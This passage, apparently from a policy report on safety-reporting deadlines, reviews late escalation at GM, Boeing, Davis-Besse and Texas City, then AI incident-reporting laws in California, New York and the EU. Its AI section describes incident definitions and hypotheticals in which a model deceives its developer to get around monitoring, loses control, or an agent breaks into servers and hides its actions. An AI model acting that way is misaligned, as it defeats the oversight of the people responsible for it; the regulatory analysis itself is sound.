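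Alarm fatigue may be less severe for a safety engineer reading reports than for a nurse responding to a monitor, because the engineer has more time to compare reports, ask questions and put the urgent ones first. This is a good reason to send early reports to a qualified person inside the company and to keep them short. A technician could have two days to describe what she saw, without having to judge how dangerous it is, and an engineer could then decide within a week whether it needs a full evaluation. The company would have to give the engineer enough time to read the reports, or they would arrive sooner but wait longer to be read.

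## What investigations of late escalation found

Accident investigators can read a company's e-mails and question its staff, so their reports give more direct evidence about late escalation than the experiments on deadlines, none of which involved a dangerous part or a worried engineer. Investigators have documented four cases in which people inside an organisation saw signs of trouble long before anyone with authority acted: a car ignition switch, an aircraft cockpit alert, a corroding reactor lid and an unsafe refinery. In a fifth case, a prompt report from one nuclear plant exposed the danger at another.

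### General Motors: 626 days after the test

In the early 2000s General Motors (GM) fitted several small cars, including the Saturn Ion and Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A bump from the driver's knee could turn it from "Run" to "Accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. The supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the switch took less force to turn than GM had specified, but the engineer in charge approved it anyway. GM accepted this account in a statement of facts when it settled a criminal case, and prosecutors attached the statement to their *Verified Complaint* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2015).

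Many people at GM soon knew about the stalling. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), which GM commissioned, described a February 2005 notice that warned dealers of a possible stall. That June, two safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily switch it off. GM's product investigators took the problem to the first stage of the recall process that summer.

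The news went no further because the people at that meeting decided stalling was not a safety problem. They don't seem to have realised that the switch also cut power to the airbags, although some GM employees had understood the connection since 2001. Engineers then judged possible fixes by their cost and rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance thought the loss of steering and brakes was dangerous enough to fix at any price, but his colleagues disagreed.

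Two later decisions hid the problem further. A senior manager kept the word "stall" out of a new bulletin to dealers to avoid attracting the attention of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one without changing the part number. Investigators then spent years wondering why newer cars had fewer airbag failures.

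GM's lawyers reopened the matter in July 2011 after seeing a pattern in crash claims. In spring 2012, GM engineers visiting a salvage yard noticed how easily a Cobalt's ignition switch turned, and they bought fish-weighing scales to measure the force needed to turn it. The next day one of them told his boss, who told a senior investigator and a company lawyer the same day. On 22 May 2012 a second test with better equipment confirmed that most of the older cars had weak switches.

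| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Second test confirms the weak switches | 22 May 2012 | – |
| Problem enters the formal recall process | 5 November 2013 | 532 |
| Three vice-presidents consider a recall and ask for more study | 17 December 2013 | 42 |
| They vote for a recall | 31 January 2014 | 45 |
| GM notifies NHTSA | 7 February 2014 | 7 |

For most of the total of 626 days, the staff involved were looking for an affordable remedy and an explanation of why newer cars were unaffected. They also wanted enough parts in stock before GM announced anything.

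Section 573.6 of Title 49 set the deadline that applied. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with GM, a manufacturer must report within 5 working days after a defect "has been determined to be safety related". A 1971 letter by Carter, in *FMVSR Interpretation*, shows that a truck maker had already asked for 15 days instead, counted from the same determination.

GM reported the switch defect on the fifth working day after its vice-presidents voted, which was on time if counted from the vote. But GM admitted breaking the rule. According to the statement of facts, the report was about 20 months late, because some staff had known since spring 2012 that the switch was a safety defect. Both GM and NHTSA had understood the duty to report to be the company's, and no employee could disclose a defect until the vice-presidents had decided that one existed. Staff could therefore delay the decision by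 not asking for it, much as the incentive models predict.

NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the most the law then allowed for a related series of violations, or about $16 for each of the 2.19 million cars recalled. Prosecutors charged GM with concealment and wire fraud because late reporting was not itself a crime, and the company forfeited $900 million. GM acknowledged 15 deaths, one of them during the 20 months of delay. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reported at least 124.

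An internal deadline would probably have achieved nothing in 2005, because the problem reached the recall process promptly and the people who received it misjudged it. In 2012 a deadline could have made a large difference. If the nuclear rule's 60-day limit on evaluations had applied to GM, counted from the test on 22 May, GM would have had to send its regulator at least an interim report by 21 July 2012, 566 days before it reported. Staff who were keeping the problem out of the formal process might have ignored that limit too, but they could not have claimed that the 60 days hadn't started.

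NHTSA chose similar remedies but didn't set a deadline in days. GM may no longer delay a recall meeting because it hasn't found the exact cause or a remedy, and it must inform the people who decide on recalls "in a reasonably expeditious manner". These duties outlast the three-year order. For one year GM also had to send NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue its investigators were considering. If GM had been sending such lists in 2011, the Cobalt's airbags should have been on one within weeks of the investigation opening.

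GM's own statistics did not reveal the problem. In November 2013 it showed NHTSA that issues had spent an average of 33 days under study in 2012 before entering the formal process, but the ignition switch had just spent about 804 days at that stage. An average based on completed recalls leaves out issues that are still open, so a regulator should also ask for the age of the oldest open cases.

NHTSA had some warning of its own. In 2007 its staff asked GM about the high number of complaints that airbags in Cobalts and Ions had failed to inflate. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaigning group, pointed out in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* that GM had sent the agency 2,004 death and injury claims involving the recalled cars. Those claims did not identify the switch as the cause, and GM's engineers did not confirm that it was until 2012.

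### Boeing: an alert that didn't work

The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. A cockpit alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two readings differed. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA*.

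Several people across Boeing knew of the fault. One of them, an authorised representative (a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf), agreed to postpone the repair until Boeing introduced a new version of the aircraft in 2020. Boeing later claimed that its senior leaders had not known. HeraldNet's *Lawmakers rip Boeing and FAA for roles in flawed Max* reported that Boeing also drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. Meanwhile, the company kept building aircraft with the same fault.

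The obvious deadline to apply was the FAA's 24-hour reporting limit for manufacturers. Boeing maintained that the alert was not a safety issue, so in its view it had made no determination that would start the 24 hours. The FAA agreed that its safety rules did not require the alert. But the agency's acting head told the committee that the alert had to work on every aircraft because it was part of the approved design. In this report's terms, Boeing had a clear nonconformance but denied having a safety defect.

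Boeing told the FAA about the missing alert only after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor had set off MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the contributing factors, partly because a working alert could have helped mechanics find the faulty sensor. The House committee said it had examined the alert as a failure of accountability, not because it considered the alert a safety issue.

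A deadline for reporting safety defects, internally or externally, would have changed little, because Boeing didn't classify the alert fault as a safety defect. A deadline that started with any known departure from the approved design would have brought the fault to the FAA's attention about a year before the crash. The report would have had to go to someone outside the 737 MAX programme, because the representative who acted for the FAA had already agreed to postpone the fix. Even then, the FAA might have accepted the postponement, and fixing the alert would not have changed the dangerous design of MCAS.

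The committee also found a more serious omission, which no reporting deadline covered. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, while federal guidelines assumed 4 seconds. Boeing had no duty to share this result with the FAA or its customers, according to Business Jet Traveler, and the committee's staff argued that it should have had one.

### Davis-Besse and the warning from Oconee

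At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, the cooling water contained boric acid, which can eat through ordinary steel when it leaks onto hot metal. Workers saw acid deposits on the reactor vessel's lid during the refuelling shutdowns of 1996, 1998 and 2000, and by 2000 some were rust-coloured. Filters elsewhere in the reactor building also began to clog with rust and acid.

Staff entered these observations in the plant's problem-reporting system, and managers knew in 2000 that deposits remained on the lid when the reactor restarted. The reports went no further because engineers blamed the deposits on flanges above the lid, which had leaked before and were more of a nuisance than a danger. This was hard to check because managers had repeatedly postponed a 1990 proposal to cut larger inspection openings.

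Criterion XVI required the plant only to act "promptly". The plant's licence was stricter, requiring operators to begin shutting down within hours if the reactor's pressure boundary leaked. But this requirement applied only once they concluded that the boundary was leaking, and they never did. The total leakage they measured stayed below the separate limit for leaks of unknown origin.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the reactor's pressure. Nobody was hurt, but the plant stayed shut for two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fined the operator $5.45 million, and the operator later paid $28 million to settle a criminal case over misleading statements to the agency.

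Workers found the hole at Davis-Besse because of a report from another plant. In early 2001 staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina saw small acid deposits on a reactor lid, traced them to cracked nozzles and told the NRC. The cracks ran around the nozzles, so one could eventually have broken off and let cooling water escape. The NRC alerted other plants in April, and in August it asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait until the end of March, and the NRC settled for mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the company's costs had strongly influenced that decision.

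Oconee sent an event report rather than a Part 21 notice, but the report did what both kinds of rule are meant to do. It worked because Oconee's staff looked for the source of the deposits and the NRC could tell other plants exactly where to look. About a year still passed between Oconee's discovery and the inspection at Davis-Besse, and the NRC knew about the cracks for most of that time.

A deadline for telling Davis-Besse's managers about the deposits would have made little difference, because they already knew. A deadline for finding the source of the acid would have been more useful, particularly if the plant had been required to send the NRC an interim report when it couldn't prove the source. Engineers might still have met that deadline by blaming the flanges again. Someone needed to challenge their explanation, and the engineers needed the larger openings to test it.

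### Texas City: managers who had heard the warnings

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack that opened to the air, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 workers and injuring 180. In its final report, published in 2007, the Chemical Safety Board counted eight serious releases from the same stack in earlier years and found that most start-ups had produced high liquid levels in the tower.

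Operators knew about these events, but neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, had investigated them. Concerns about the refinery's general condition reached much more senior people. Consultants surveyed the workforce shortly before the explosion and told managers that many workers feared a catastrophe. A safety plan for 2005 warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. In 2002, BP's engineers had proposed connecting the stack to a flare, which burns off escaping gas, but the company chose a cheaper option. Its executives had cut the refinery's fixed costs by about a quarter after buying Amoco, and in 2004 they asked for another cut of the same size.

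OSHA already required companies to start an investigation within 48 hours of any incident that could reasonably have led to a catastrophe. Each serious release from the stack fit that description, so BP probably missed the deadline several times. OSHA fined BP about $21 million for violations it found after the explosion.

BP then appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel reported in 2007 that executives either had not received information about weaknesses at particular refineries or had not responded effectively to what they received. It also found that BP had treated declining rates of personal injury as a sign that its processes were safe. Injury rates can decline because a refinery prevents more falls and cuts, even while the danger of an explosion grows.

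A shorter escalation deadline would therefore have helped at most with the uninvestigated releases, and only if operators had recognised them as near misses. The larger problem was money. A deadline for fixing known hazards, with an automatic report to the board if it was missed, might have forced BP's directors to accept the risk openly or pay to remove it.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

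Investigators studied the first four cases because they ended in deaths or a narrow escape. Concerns that prove harmless rarely get the same scrutiny, so these cases alone cannot show whether delay makes accidents more likely. Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 safety concerns a year and takes more than two months to escalate 900 of them. If 10 of the 1,000 lead to accidents and delay has no effect, about 9 of those accidents will still follow a long delay. To learn whether delay matters, a researcher would have to compare the accident rate among the 900 slow cases with the rate among the 100 fast ones.

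The Oconee case has the opposite bias because it stands out for ending well. Many prompt reports lead to no repair anywhere, and a fair test would have to count those too.

Knowing the outcome also makes early signs look clearer than they were. In a 1975 study, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events, and those who were told the outcome judged it to have been more likely beforehand than those who weren't. Davis-Besse's engineers had seen leaking flanges before, so rust-coloured acid on the reactor lid would have been a less obvious warning to them than it is to anyone who knows about the hole beneath it.

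Judgements that people made at the time are a partial safeguard. Such evidence is strong against GM, because a police officer and a university team each linked the switch to the airbags in 2007 after examining a single fatal crash. At Texas City, the workers' fears and the safety plan's warning also came before the explosion. There is less such evidence against Boeing, where the argument over whether the alert mattered continued after the crash.

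The investigators also had clients and opponents. GM paid for the Valukas report, which the Center for Auto Safety (2014), in a letter to Valukas, called in effect a "corporate defense against criminal charges". GM negotiated the later statement of facts with prosecutors, who had reason to stress what the company knew. Democratic staff alone wrote the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's full report on Boeing, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The dates in these accounts are more reliable than the explanations, because most of the dates come from documents that people wrote before they knew what would happen.

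## What audits and statistical studies of reporting deadlines found

A study that counts thousands of reports avoids one bias of accident investigations, because it includes problems that did not lead to accidents. Researchers and auditors have counted reports from European aviation, American nuclear plants and makers of medical devices. There is reasonable evidence that a package of rules containing deadlines produced more reports in Europe. The evidence on reporting speed comes from medical devices, and it shows how often companies miss a deadline, but not how quickly they would report without one. None of these studies shows that a deadline prevented accidents.

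### More reports in European aviation

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) covers the first years of Europe's 72-hour reporting limits, from 2015 to 2019.

Consultants working for the Commission used interrupted time series analysis to estimate the regulation's effect. They modelled how the number of reports had changed with air traffic and other variables from 2009 to 2015, projected that pattern to 2019, and compared the projection with the actual number of reports. As a hypothetical example, suppose reports had always grown in line with traffic. If traffic then grew by 20% and reports by 45%, the consultants would attribute the extra 25 percentage points to the regulation.

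The number of reports grew more than projected. The EU's central database received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019, an increase of about 45%. For comparison, passenger numbers grew by 26% between 2014 and 2018.

The growth between those two figures was probably uneven. The database held 1,125,264 reports at the end of 2014 and 2,548,578 in 2019. Subtracting the reports for 2015 and 2019 from the increase leaves about 930,000 for 2016 to 2018, or 310,000 a year, which is more than in 2019. Annual reporting may have peaked before 2019. National authorities may also have uploaded a backlog of older reports, in which case part of the growth would not reflect an increase in reporting. Or the figures may be inconsistent, because they came from two different EU bodies.

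Interrupted time series also cannot separate the effect of the deadlines from the effects of other changes made at the same time. The regulation covered more kinds of occurrence than the directive it replaced, required companies to set up voluntary reporting systems and included protections for people who report. A longer list of reportable occurrences would raise the number of reports even if everyone missed the deadlines. The same problem arises in India. According to *Implementation of adverse event reporting for medical devices, India*, reports increased markedly after new rules took effect in 2017, but the authorities had also introduced simpler ways of reporting.

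Reporting can remain incomplete even when the number of reports rises. In the European Commission's survey, 45 of 71 respondents believed that the system collected every occurrence that endangered safety. National authorities, which made up about a third of all the survey's respondents, were generally satisfied with the information they were getting. Companies and their associations, which are closer to the events, said that some occurrences still went unreported.

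The consultants calculated that reports were about 10% more complete than they would have been without the regulation, based on how many mandatory fields were filled in. This measure counts wrong entries as complete, so it cannot show whether reports became more accurate.

### Nuclear defects that nobody reported

American nuclear law has an internal deadline, but some plants were not reporting defects under that rule at all. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011) is based on a 2010 review of how the NRC applied Part 21 to operating plants.

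NRC staff had already reviewed ten months of event reports and found 24 that appeared to involve a defect no one had reported under Part 21. The auditors searched an overlapping period and found 11 such reports. The staff agreed with them on 5, and either disagreed on the other 6 or could not decide from the information in the reports. Some of the auditors' cases may be among the staff's 24, so the two counts can't simply be added.

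Neither count includes defects that never led to an event report. The auditors read the control-room logs of three reactors for the last quarter of 2009. For every failure of a safety-related component that was serious enough to report as an event, they found several that were not. Many of these less serious failures may have been ordinary wear, which Part 21 does not cover, so the number of unreported defects is unknown.

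The main cause was a disagreement about what Part 21 requires. Suppose a plant has three cooling pumps and one fails because of a manufacturing flaw. The other two keep working, so the plant has not lost a safety function and need not file an event report. Section 206, the law behind Part 21, still covers the flaw if it *could* create a substantial safety hazard, for instance because the other two pumps have it too. But since 1991 Part 21 has allowed operating plants to meet their duty by evaluating and reporting under the event-reporting rules. In its notice explaining the change, the NRC added that if an event was not reportable, the evaluation alone satisfied Part 21.

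Companies running at least 28% of the country's 104 reactors followed this reading as standard practice, and some NRC inspectors shared it. The reading was reasonable because it came almost directly from the NRC's notice, but the auditors thought it conflicted with the statute. Even if the law allowed the companies to follow it, another plant with the same pump might never have received a warning.

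The companies also had little reason to read the rule more strictly, because the expected fine for not reporting a defect was close to zero. Routine NRC inspections did not check defect reporting, and for at least eight years the NRC had not fined a plant for failing to report a defect.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General made five recommendations, including that the NRC rewrite Part 21 to match the statute. In an NRC memo six years later, *Status of Recommendations*, Ordaz (2017) reported that two were closed. The NRC had corrected its guidance on event reports and added defect reporting to its routine inspections. It had abandoned the rewrite when it reordered priorities across the agency. Instead, staff planned to endorse, by spring 2018, guidelines written by the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute. Part 21 still overlaps with the event-reporting rules.

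Part 21's internal time limits could not speed up the reporting of these defects, because the companies did not think they had to report them separately. The auditors did not measure how quickly plants dealt with the defects they did acknowledge, so the audit does not show whether those limits work when companies follow them.

Auditors also tend to look where someone already suspects a problem, so their findings may be worse than average. NRC inspectors had noticed possible unreported defects at one plant in 2009, a year before the audit began. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* lists a 2015 review of the government's oversight of vehicle defects and recalls, the year after General Motors recalled its ignition switches.

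### How late device makers are

The European Commission gave no figures on how quickly aviation reports arrive. Reporting times are much better measured for medical devices, whose makers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death, serious injury or malfunction. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) compared the date each manufacturer said it learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report.

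BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of 4,432,548 reports received from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022.

| Time from the manufacturer learning of the event to the FDA receiving the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
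| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports, or 16% of those with usable dates, were demonstrably late. BMJ Group's headline figure of more than 1.2 million late reports also includes reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time.

Two-thirds of the late reports arrived more than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event. Needing an extra week or two to finish enquiries would not explain so long a delay. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* says the researchers considered whether manufacturers may knowingly withhold reports or may need time to verify what happened. Larger fines would suit deliberate withholding, while an interim report would suit a manufacturer that is still verifying the event. The researchers could not tell from the data which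 explanation was more common.

Reports of more serious events were late less often. At least 7% of reports of deaths were late, compared with 13% for injuries and 14% for malfunctions. Manufacturers may take more care over deaths, or they may expect a hospital or a bereaved family to contact the FDA anyway. But among reports with usable dates, those about the highest-risk class of devices were late most often, at 22.4%, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class.

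Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Lateness should have been more widespread if the 30-day limit were unworkable. According to MedTech Dive, the researchers suggested that more active enforcement could deter late reporting. Because the late reports were so concentrated, the FDA could start with very few companies.

The true delays may be longer than these figures suggest. The FDA's deadline runs from when any employee becomes aware of an event, but a manufacturer might enter the date its complaints department heard about it. The 30-day test also seems lenient for urgent reports, which are due within 5 working days. Under that test, an urgent report that arrived on day 20 would count as on time.

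Everhart and colleagues measured compliance with the deadline, but they had no comparison group of manufacturers without one, so their study can't show whether the deadline made reporting faster. The 71% who reported on time might have been nearly as quick without a legal limit, or they might have taken months.

These results apply only partly to nuclear suppliers or aircraft factories. A device report often starts with a complaint from a hospital or patient, so someone outside the company already knows about the problem. In the valve example, nobody outside the technician's company knew that the valve had opened late. Device makers also file more than a million reports a year, so reporting is a routine job for trained staff. A valve maker may face a serious defect only once every several years and spend most of the time before reporting it working out whether it is dangerous.

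The device figures do have the advantage of covering internal delay. The 30 days start when any employee learns of an event, so they include the time it takes to pass the news up through the company.

### What happened to the extra reports

Many aviation companies told the European Commission that the deadlines were too tight. Airlines and air traffic service providers had particular trouble with the 72-hour deadline. Many companies found 30 days too short for a preliminary analysis, and most found three months too short for a final one. Companies have an interest in longer deadlines, and the regulation allows extra time when they can justify it. But the Commission accepted that short deadlines, together with a long list of mandatory fields, might have made reports less accurate or less complete.

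The Commission estimated that the regulation cost the industry about €15.3 million in 2018 and national authorities about €7.7 million a year. Together, these costs come to roughly €80 per report at the 2019 volume of reports. The industry estimate is very uncertain because only three companies completed the cost questionnaire.

The handling of reports after they arrived was a more serious problem. National authorities said that collecting and processing reports left little time for analysis, and the European Commission saw no improvement in analysis or follow-up. At an industry workshop, 23 of 25 representatives said it was unclear what the authorities did with reports. Companies described the database as a "black hole", and the lack of feedback discouraged them from reporting. The authorities' situation resembles that of the overloaded safety office in the earlier example.

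Work on mandatory reports may also have displaced voluntary ones. The consultation found a shortage of voluntary reports about hazards outside the official list, partly because companies were using their limited staff to meet the mandatory requirements and partly because of confusion about what a voluntary report should cover. If limited staffing was an important reason, the regulation gained some of its extra reports by drawing effort away from reporting early concerns about hazards that nobody had thought to list.

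Protection for people who report was also patchy. The Commission found that 11 member states had not designated a body to enforce the just culture rules. Only 4 of 31 participants at the industry workshop knew of such a body in their own country.

### Whether accidents fell

The accident rate in European civil aviation fell from 3.5 per million flights before the regulation to 1.3 afterwards, but it had been falling since 2014, and the regulation did not apply until November 2015. Airlines and regulators were also making other safety improvements throughout the period, including wider use of safety management systems.

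The European Commission acknowledged that it was almost impossible to model how many accidents would have happened without the regulation, but concluded that the regulation had contributed to the decline "to some extent". This is plausible, since a report can lead an airline to fix a fault or retrain its crews. The statistics fit this conclusion, but they would look much the same if the regulation had prevented no accidents.

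The same weakness affects the Commission's comparison of costs and benefits. The Commission valued the benefits for 2015 to 2019 at €66.48 million, or 1.14 times the costs, based on an estimate of the accidents and serious incidents that the regulation might have prevented. If the true benefits were an eighth smaller, they would not have covered the costs, so the Commission's statement that the regulation brought "considerably more benefits than costs" is too strong.

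### Testing an internal deadline

None of these studies isolates the effect of an internal deadline. The European figures combine the effects of the employee's deadline, the employer's deadline and many other changes. The device figures cover the time from when the company first became aware of the event to when the FDA received the report, but they don't show when a manager heard about it.

A large company could run a fairer test. If it had 40 sites, it could randomly choose 20 where staff must report any safety concern to a named officer within two working days. The other 20 would change nothing. Every site would record when somebody first noticed each problem and when the officer heard about it, and an outsider would check a sample of the dates against test logs and messages. After a year, the company could see how many days sooner officers heard about problems at the sites with the limit.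 It could also count how many of the extra reports were trivial and ask staff whether the limit had made them more or less willing to speak up.

Pipeline records might provide a cheaper but weaker test, because each report of a dangerous condition gives the dates of discovery and determination. If many determinations fell just before the backstop of 10 working days, this would suggest that the backstop was leading engineers to decide sooner. However, operators supply both dates, and the files leave out most conditions that operators repaired before a report was due.

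Neither test would show whether internal deadlines prevent accidents. If each of the 40 sites had a serious accident once every 100 years on average, each group of 20 would have an average of two accidents in a decade. If the deadline halved the risk, the group with the deadline would average one, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

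## AI developers: reporting laws and company procedures as written

California and the European Union set deadlines for AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The fixed deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, whereas a nuclear supplier can take 69 days to give its first notice. But the AI rules cover few events in which nobody gets hurt, and most of them let the company decide how quickly information must be passed on internally.

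### California: 15 days from discovery

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), it applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

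Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the report to give only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more. Most of the 15 days is therefore time for finding out what happened and deciding whether the law covers it.

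SB 53 does not define discovery or specify whose knowledge counts. Unlike the nuclear rule, it does not tie discovery to a document, so a California regulator would have to argue about whether an engineer's suspicion, a team's findings or a committee's conclusion amounted to discovery. The law also sets no deadline for a company that takes months to reach a conclusion.

A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face the civil penalty.

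The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that combines incidents and removes names. These rules protect trade secrets and security details, but a yearly summary is too slow to warn other developers about a flaw they may share. The office can send individual reports to the federal government or other state agencies, which might act sooner. Members of the public can also report incidents, which helps when an outsider is the first to notice one.

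### What counts as a critical safety incident

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first involves a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

| What happens | Must it cause harm? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes |
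| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No, but it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

If thieves copy a powerful model's weights and nobody is injured, the theft does not meet the first definition, and it does not meet the second until harm follows. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. It is unclear whether the resulting harm must reach those figures or whether less harm is enough once the risk has materialised.

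Suppose an AI agent (a model that can use software and act by itself) breaks into another company's servers and copies files. Nobody is injured, and the damage comes to $2 million. The developer has lost control of its model, but loss of control does not count without an injury. The agent may have deceived the company it attacked, but the fourth definition requires it to have deceived its own developer.

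If the agent also hid its actions from the developer's monitors, the company would have to judge whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. This judgement resembles the one required by the "substantial safety hazard" standard in nuclear regulation, and people could take weeks to agree on it. The fourth definition also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exception is sensible because developers would otherwise have to report tests that worked as planned. But a developer might try to apply it to a test of hacking ability in which the model unexpectedly deceived its supervisors.

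The first three definitions work like accident reporting, whereas the nuclear and chemical rules also cover dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. Only California's fourth definition comes close to this, and it covers just one kind of warning sign. The narrow definition does spare the Office of Emergency Services from sorting through trivial reports.

It also weakens the 24-hour rule, which covers only dangers that qualify as critical safety incidents. If a model seems likely to kill someone tomorrow, its developer does not have to report that within 24 hours unless the model has already caused qualifying harm or deceived the developer.

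### New York: 72 hours from a reasonable belief

New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state. According to The National Law Review, a frontier developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The act also sets a 24-hour limit for imminent danger, which works much like California's. The state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law.

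The reasonable-belief trigger makes it harder for a company to delay its report by postponing its conclusion. Suppose an engineer notices on Monday 5 April 2027 that a model may have hidden its actions from a monitor. By Friday 16 April, her team has enough evidence for a reasonable belief that this was a critical safety incident. A committee formally agrees on Monday 3 May.

| Law and trigger | Clock starts | Report due |
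|---|---|---|
| New York, reasonable belief | 16 April | 19 April |
| California, if the first observation is discovery | 5 April | 20 April |
| California, if reasonable belief is discovery | 16 April | 1 May |
| California, if the formal conclusion is discovery | 3 May | 18 May |

On the reading most favourable to the company, the New York report is due 29 days before the California one. The New York time limit is 12 days shorter, and the other 17 days come from the difference in what starts the clock.

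The New York deadline also leaves less time for internal escalation. In the example, the 72 hours run over a weekend, so before Monday the team needs to reach someone who can authorise a report. But the law sets no deadline for the engineer to tell her team, and a company could still argue that it had not learned what only she knew. The GDPR leaves the same uncertainty.

The National Law Review advises companies to record when they learned the relevant facts, who assessed them and when they decided whether to report. It also recommends naming backup staff and running a simulated incident to see whether warnings reach the right people. These are sensible ways to meet the deadline, and dated records would help the state check whether a company had met it.

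New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation of the Act and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties cover failing to report incidents and failing to follow the company's own published safety framework. The Act does not let private individuals sue over violations.

### Europe: two to 15 days

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". These providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The fixed deadlines are in a code of practice that companies can sign to help show that they comply.

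According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the code's safety chapter has applied since August 2025 and OpenAI has signed the whole code. The code gives a provider two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

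Each limit runs from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. The provider must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model led to the harm. It must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of the resolution. These updates give the authorities a better chance of noticing a stalled investigation than a nuclear interim report does.

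The code covers more than California's definition because it counts a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody is injured. But The Next Web noted that the code does not clearly cover misbehaviour that causes neither a security breach nor measurable harm, such as OpenAI's agents writing thousands of posts on a disused website.

A multinational developer also has to work out which part of the company must be aware of an incident for the reporting deadline to start. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names its Irish subsidiary as the provider in the EU and a separate American company as responsible for complying with SB 53. If an engineer in San Francisco discovers an incident, the Irish subsidiary may hear of it days later. Treating the whole group as aware when the engineer discovers the incident would remove any advantage from that delay.

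Article 73 instead covers providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must report a serious incident immediately after establishing that their system caused it or is reasonably likely to have done so, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These limits are a backstop to the duty to report immediately, like the one for dangerous pipelines. A provider may file an incomplete report first. Companies have little experience of this duty because the EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems.

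### California's internal deadlines

Mayer Brown explains that SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to provide a reasonable process through which certain employees can report a danger anonymously. The statute protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law.

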